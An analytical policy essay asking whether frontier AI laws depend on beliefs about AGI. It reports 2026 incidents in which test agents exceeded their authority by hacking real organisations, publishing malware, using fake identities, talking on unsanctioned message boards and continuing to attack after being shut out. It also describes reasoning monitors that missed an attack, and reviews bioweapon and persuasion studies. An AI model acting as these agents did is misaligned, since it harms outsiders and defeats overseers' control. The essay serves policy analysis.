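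AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI notes that this does not fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

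Anthropic's models have caused harm during tests, although it is hard to say how much. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic replayed that case, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

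Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, and in July it described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. It withdrew that judgment in September, after more careful study. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not. Making the evidence clearer did not change its behaviour much, and it backed down only when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof.

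AISI reached much the same conclusion about its own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers repeatedly edited the model's notes to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

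Mythos 5 may be unusually bad. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI case from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies. Newer models are not always better. In one of Anthropic's simulations, its newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

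These incidents are good evidence for the third step of the argument, because the outsiders had not agreed to take part in a test. They are weaker evidence of how often such incidents will happen. All of them occurred while people were asking models to hack, usually without the safeguards that customers get, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, predicts that future failures will have far greater consequences. This is plausible because the models are getting better at hacking, but the prediction extrapolates from incidents that did limited damage.

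The incidents also change which part of the argument matters most, because none of them required access to the models to spread. Some of the models were internal and had never been used by a customer, and the testers ran the others in configurations that were not on sale.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments, not from recorded attacks. In most published experiments, people answer questions or plan procedures without entering a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, ten people with no scientific background did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people who had a scientific background and could program did longer coding tasks, typically one each. A study like this can test whether a model helps a beginner find the right answer, but not whether the beginner could then keep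 cells alive in a dish.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the ordinary internet and the other half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

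The models made little difference to how many people finished. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

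People who think the danger is exaggerated can fairly cite this trial, which is much better evidence about laboratory work than a score on a biology exam. According to Computer Weekly's summary, AISI claimed in its December 2025 report that some systems were putting higher-level laboratory expertise within laypeople's reach. The trial, which used models from a few months earlier, suggests this claim was at least premature.

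The result is less reassuring than it looks, however. Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The models are also well over a year old. A trial with the models of late 2026 might come out differently, partly because people have had more practice using AI.

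The trial also tested novices, while Transformer's main biological example is an expert with bad intentions. An expert already has the manual skills that the undergraduates lacked, and might only need help with the design. It would be hard to test that ethically. The case for regulating AI because of biological weapons therefore still depends on extrapolation and on how many people an engineered disease could kill. That may justify some precautions, but it is not a recorded harm.

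### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is almost the reverse, since AI persuades people very well in experiments but there is very little sign of this elsewhere. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to change their mind, and rated it again. AI moved their views 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

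The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, and those with the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccurate claims, which is probably the most worrying result in the paper.

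In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. In the policy experiments, AI's effect on people's views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

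Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But this may not matter much in practice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

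The two sets of results are compatible. AI is very persuasive when someone discusses a question with it, but most people do not discuss economic policy with chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. This is too strong, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, and the eight-week experiment covered only one policy. A company that moved opinion by one point on many questions at once could decide a close election, though nobody has shown that a company can move opinion this way.

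Persuasion also fits the five-step argument rather badly. People usually choose to have a conversation and can end it, so it is harder to say that they never agreed to the risk. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The evidence on inaccurate claims blurs this distinction, since people cannot reject a false reason they do not recognise as false. Fraud is a more convincing example than elections, because a swindler needs only one person willing to keep talking. Mythos 5 attempted this kind of deception with its fake identities, but the maintainer did not fall for them.

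### Harm to users

Chatbots may also harm the people who use them, as GPT-4o's flattery may have done. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued it in October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI, which was also facing more than a dozen private suits, says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

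These are allegations, and causation is hard to establish. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, and people in distress may be especially likely to confide in one. A record of a conversation can show that a chatbot gave a terrible answer to a particular person, but not whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall, which is what a legislator would most like to know.

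Still, a legislator does not need that number to require that chatbots stop encouraging people to hurt themselves. Researchers can also measure flattery. AISI, for instance, found that how users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. This suggests that developers could test for flattery before release, and that a regulator could check whether they had.

The argument from harm to users does not depend on AGI, and hardly depends on superhuman ability. A small, cheap chatbot can flatter a lonely teenager about as well as an expensive one. Harm to users is therefore a better reason to regulate chatbots than to regulate frontier developers in particular. People who cite it in support of a frontier AI bill should explain why the bill would help.

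### Whether loss of control requires AGI

Transformer concedes that loss of control, unlike the other dangers, depends on AGI, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that this is only partly right. Loss of control in the broad sense means that a system exceeds its authority and people cannot readily stop it. The evidence that systems exceed their authority is much stronger than the evidence that people cannot readily stop them.

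The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly exceeded their authority. OpenAI had not asked them to talk to one another or to attack another company, and many of them noted that the attack was out of scope. The case of Opus 4.7 is less clear, because Anthropic's instructions did not say which systems the model could attack, and it wrongly assumed that a real company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That looks more like recklessness than defiance, though the distinction may not matter to the company whose records it deleted.

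It is more debatable whether people could readily stop the agents. AISI shut down its whole exercise within an hour of noticing strange traffic, but by then agents had been misbehaving, in one run or another, for about three days. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, long after the test had ended. In these cases people could easily have stopped the agents but did not know they needed to. The OpenAI case comes closer to a loss of control. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after Hugging Face had shut them out on 13 July.

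Monitoring may also get harder. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Nobody had to decide whether any of these models was AGI before investigating them, cutting off their access or suing their developer. A regulator could also require companies to keep agents within their authorised tasks, and to report any failure to do so, without mentioning general intelligence. Transformer's concession is therefore unnecessary for loss of control in the broad sense.

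The concession is more reasonable if loss of control means that people could never get control back. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises it had set them, and most of the OpenAI agents did not persist after their runs ended. To escape permanently, a system would probably have to copy itself, pay for computers and stay hidden while people looked for it. Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, but it failed.

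Even permanent escape would not require a system to match people at *most* cognitive tasks. It could be bad at law, medicine and teaching and still be very hard to find. But it would need varied skills, including hacking, long-term planning and dealing with people, and a system with all of them might well be close to AGI by most definitions. Permanent loss of control therefore probably depends on something like AGI in practice, though a regulator could test for each skill without deciding whether together they amount to AGI.

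## How laws decide which AI developers to regulate

Officials in California and Brussels can enforce their rules on frontier AI without deciding whether any model is AGI. A few bills elsewhere would ban superintelligence by name, but most laws and proposals select developers by the computing power used in training, what their models can do in tests, how much harm those models might cause, or the size of the company. Some of the duties in these texts are still mainly precautions against systems more capable than today's.

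Most American laws combine several criteria. Computing power usually determines whether a developer has any duties, company size determines how many, and a definition of catastrophe determines which risks it must look for. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will find and reduce severe risks.

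| Rule | Computing power | Size test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk rules) | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as a presumption | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue the previous year | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
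| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending over three years; heaviest above $5 billion and from $10 billion | Bill in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing | At least $500 million from the system the previous year | Bill in the House |

The federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress but face a president who has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In November, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, outlined a revision that, unlike the July text, would let states keep stricter laws.

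### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the standard is other models rather than human ability, a model can qualify without being close to AGI. The comparison would be hard to make for every new model, so the act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

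The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as how autonomously the model works, which tools it can use and how many businesses rely on it.

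California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or has started to train one and intends to use that much. A "foundation model" must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition therefore requires generality but not human-level ability.

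Drafters like to use training compute as the test because a developer can calculate its total before training begins. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider when it reviews the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027: whether developers can find out early if the law applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test of a finished model's capabilities would do poorly on the first criterion because nobody can run it until the model exists.

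To see how the lines work, suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses on each piece of text. The training text is 40 trillion tokens long, a token being a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So the total is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens:

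6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Suppose a company trains a model with 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is almost ten times the European threshold and 4% below the Californian one. The company then uses another 10<sup>25</sup> operations on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers to practice tasks. The total rises to 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model now counts as a frontier model in California because SB 53 adds any later training to the original run.

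It is less clear what else counts. The company might have used an older model of the same size to write 6 trillion tokens of training text. Writing takes only the first two operations per parameter, so this would use 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to put the model over California's threshold even without the reinforcement learning. The recitals of the EU act count computing used to generate such text, but SB 53 doesn't mention it, so the company could reasonably argue that SB 53 didn't cover its model.

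Disputes like this are part of the case against compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Dean Ball, who thinks existing law can handle today's models, wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. They ask whether a training run that crashes and restarts should count twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A company might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train the next model with too little compute to be covered. Legislators could answer all of these questions, but states may answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training around the answers.

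Their more serious objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Such models do better when they reason for longer. The model in the example uses about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token it writes, so reasoning for a million tokens instead of a thousand takes a thousand times as much computing. The extra computing may let it solve a much harder problem, but it doesn't count toward the training total.

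Better training methods have a similar effect. If researchers could get the same abilities with half the computation, the model in the example would need only 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. It would be just as dangerous as before, but SB 53 would no longer apply to it.

As computing gets cheaper, more unremarkable models will exceed the threshold. JD Supra, a legal news site, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A single threshold can therefore miss small, efficient models that warrant regulation while covering large, ordinary ones that don't.

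The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address only half of this problem. The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet it would also require that official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold if a dangerous model can now be trained with less computing. The bill seems designed mainly to avoid regulating too many companies.

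None of these thresholds depends on a claim about AGI, although the American one, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, began as a forecast. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above it especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, chose that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. A legislator could accept that guess while thinking that AGI was impossible.

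### Tested capabilities

A capability threshold needs no proxy, because the duty depends on what a model can do. The legal test in the EU's AI Act is based on capability, although the act uses compute as a shortcut. None of the American laws and bills in the table sets a capability threshold. SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead require each large developer to set its own. The developer must explain which abilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them.

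When developers write their own frameworks, the tests are written by the companies that understand the models, and they can change without a new statute. But a company can also choose lenient tests. The RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a company that commits to little has little risk of being penalized. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should help if the requirements are specific.

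Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons not to base coverage itself on capability. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous properties are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to observe. Worst of all, a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under regulation. This last problem largely disappears if the company is already covered for another reason and has to test anyway. California and New York use compute to establish that coverage.

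OpenAI has nevertheless asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", in a September 2026 essay by its head of global affairs, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). But Lehane also wants the rules to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and spare startups, so coverage would depend on the company as well as the model. "Capability-based" seems to mean mainly that obligations should grow with a model's abilities.

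OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Outside experts would also regularly assess developers above certain capability thresholds, which the blueprint does not specify. The blueprint mentions AGI once, in a sentence about what the world needs if AGI is to benefit everyone, and nothing in the proposal depends on that sentence.

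OpenAI has an obvious interest in an evaluator that cannot block a model's release. Still, the proposal would give the government information about models before their public release, and OpenAI would have to publish the findings and its response. If an evaluation found something alarming, a company would find it awkward to release the model, even though it legally could.

The federal government had meanwhile begun to examine models before release without a new statute. On 2 June 2026, the date of the blueprint, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and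 Lennett, 2026) reports that officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for deciding which models the order covers.

The same month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House sent draft standards to the leading laboratories in July but published nothing that month.

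This system grew out of worries about security, particularly hacking, and AGI played no formal part in it. The order also set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws. Trahan has given a similar reason for supporting the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. This is a clear example of a specific ability leading to government action.

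But it is a poor model for a law. A developer cannot read a classified benchmark to find out whether its next model is covered, and a company that declines a voluntary request may reasonably fear export controls. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the Anthropic decision, and a legal technology firm sued. Some of the tests may have to stay secret, since publishing them could help attackers, but the government could still publish the rules for who must take them and what happens based on the results.

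Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a more regular system. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and information about training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

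A bill's test may reveal little about its sponsor's fears. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writes of hurtling "towards AGI and the unknown" and of an existential threat to humankind. But a senator who feared only hacking could also vote for release approvals, and officials could refuse approval because of a model's hacking ability without taking a view on AGI.

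### The size of the possible harm

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

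This definition determines what a developer has to look for, and only indirectly affects whether the law covers that developer. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. Any frontier developer, large or small, has to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. New York will allow 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

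The definition also includes a version of marginal risk, because it excludes information that someone could find in much the same form without using a foundation model. On weapons, SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", which compares a model with people but in only one field. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces that phrase with a test of whether the assistance is publicly available. This test is easier to apply because a regulator can search for the information instead of deciding how much an expert knows.

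The single-incident requirement excludes harms that add up across many separate cases. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides over a year, each would be a separate incident and none would come near the threshold. Small frauds against a million people would probably not count either. This may be reasonable, since consumer law deals with such cases, but it means that the AI laws do not cover the best-documented harms to chatbot users.

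The reporting rules in force would also not have covered much of what alarmed legislators in 2026. SB 53 covers loss of control and theft of a model's weights only if they cause death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring. But that clause requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for both loss of control and unauthorised access to weights, so its sponsors may have noticed the gap.

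Lehane suggests a narrower rule. Companies would have to notify anyone whose security their models bypassed without permission, if the models then accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The rule covers what happened to Hugging Face almost exactly, and a company could apply it without estimating whether 50 people might have died.

Another part of the FRONTIER Act depends much more on such estimates. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the under secretary, to assess whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

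Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year through medical research but might help someone cause an epidemic that killed 10 million people. If the chance of the epidemic were one in 100,000 a year, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and the model would pass the bill's test. If the chance were one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and the model would fail. No existing evaluation can distinguish between those two probabilities, so an assessor would have to rely on judgment. People who expect AI to transform the world soon would probably give higher estimates of both the benefits and the risks. Beliefs about the future of AI could therefore decide the result, even though the bill's test does not mention AGI.

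The bill's strongest power relies on the same definition. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. Developers could challenge the order at a hearing where the government would have to justify it. These limits would make it hard to use the power against a serious danger that was several years away.

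### The type of company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly decide whom to regulate by looking at companies instead of models. They point out that American law already treats drugs and banks differently. A drug takes years to develop and does not change once on the market, so regulators approve each drug. Financial products change constantly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators mostly supervise the bank. Frontier AI is much more like banking in this respect.

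They also argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if none of them reached a compute threshold. A company might also have one model that can act skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker one that has a lot of it. Each might be fairly safe separately, but someone who combined them could do serious damage.

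Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Under a law that regulates the company, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling. It would file an extra report if it made a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

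As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect legislators to need to change a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A spending threshold would also spare startups and let officials concentrate on a few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the rules should be, and think a law could require anything from simple disclosure to the kind of supervision nuclear plants receive.

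Their sample definition reintroduces AGI, though, because it covers research that aims at models with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company could claim that it was only building useful software and had no such aim, and people would then argue about what AGI means when reviewing the company's accounts rather than its research. The phrase is also unnecessary, since the FRONTIER Act defines AI spending without it, as the total spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI.

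Companies might split up to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few serious competitors. A rule for large companies would also miss dangerous abilities if they spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient. The gap is substantial, given how quickly open-weight models have caught up at hacking, but no compute threshold closes it either.

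Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends tying the bill's coverage to research spending on the grounds that it spares smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It also may not stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, or punish them for doing so. A large developer must also have a safety framework. New York will require large developers to file an ownership statement and help fund the office that regulates them. The state has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general has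 announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

But all three texts still regulate only developers that cross the compute threshold. A company whose models all stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have no obligations, however much it spent. The frameworks also apply only to a company's *frontier* models, so they would not cover a rich developer's small but capable model, which is the problem o1-mini illustrated.

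Revenue tests create another gap. A laboratory might raise billions from investors and train enormous models without selling anything. It would not count as large in California or New York, or under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that requires revenue as well as spending. A company that planned to keep its models private until they were superintelligent would therefore have fewer duties than one selling chatbots to businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a test of spending alone, which would close this gap.

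The AI Kill Switch Act has a more serious version of the same problem, because it would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

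### Where expectations about future systems return

These laws go beyond present systems mainly in their provisions on loss of control. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all list evading human control as a route to catastrophe. All three also treat some losses of control as reportable incidents, though none defines "loss of control". Both state laws also require large developers to plan for models that get around oversight during internal use.

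When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, these clauses were largely predictions. The legislature found only that there was "concern" that advanced systems could have such capabilities. Incidents over the following year supported part of the predictions, because models did exceed their authority. The catastrophe clause, however, applies only if a model escapes control in a way that could kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Justifying that clause still requires a forecast about more capable systems, though not about AGI.

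Europe's rules are more explicit. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to assess four risks for every model in the systemic-risk group: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible causes. The AI Act's recitals also mention models that copy themselves or train other models. A developer that considers loss of control unrealistic can still comply by testing for these capabilities and reporting that its model lacks them.

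The clearest expectations about the future concern recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's blueprint calls potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. Under the proposal, developers would share measurements of their progress towards it with CAISI, and outside assessors would check those measurements. Policymakers could then decide whether further safeguards were needed.

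Any law about recursive self-improvement would need a more consistent definition than OpenAI's. The June blueprint describes it as AI speeding up AI development, and reports "early signs" of it in current systems. In September, Lehane wrote that AI was already accelerating parts of AI research, but that this "is not recursive self-improvement" and the fully autonomous kind was not happening. A company might already have something to report under the June definition, but could wait under the September one until people had almost no part in the work. A regulator could avoid the dispute by asking companies for figures, for example on how much of their research their models carry out and how much this speeds up the work.

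To require such figures, lawmakers need only believe that recursive self-improvement is possible and would matter. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The incidents of 2026 are reason enough to consider both measures. But the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Officials would then have to decide how fast is too fast, which they could hardly do without a view of what those capabilities were leading to.

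## Which measures need a belief about AGI and which do not

Limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow clearly depend on expectations about the future. It is less obvious whether most other measures do, and people often call a measure sensible "whatever happens" without doing the simple arithmetic that would test that claim.

### A test for any measure

Let p be the probability that AGI comes soon. For each measure, estimate the net benefit (benefits minus costs) if AGI comes soon, and again if it doesn't. If both figures are positive, the measure is better than doing nothing whatever p is, so its supporters need no opinion about AGI. If one figure is positive and the other negative, supporters have to believe that p lies on the right side of a break-even value. For a measure that gains B if AGI comes soon and loses C if it doesn't, the break-even value is:

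p = C / (B + C)

Suppose a legislature can choose only one of three options. The payoffs here are purely illustrative.

| Option | Payoff if AGI comes soon | Payoff if it doesn't | Expected net benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 20 | 2 | 2 + 18p | 10 |
| Licensing | 30 | −10 | 40p − 10 | 18 |
| Promoting open models | −40 | 8 | 8 − 48p | 70 |

Incident reporting costs little and gives officials some warning whether or not AGI is close. Licensing might keep a dangerous system off the market if AGI is close, but otherwise it mostly protects big companies from small ones. Open models spread the benefits of an ordinary technology widely, but if AGI comes soon, they also give anyone access to a dangerous system.

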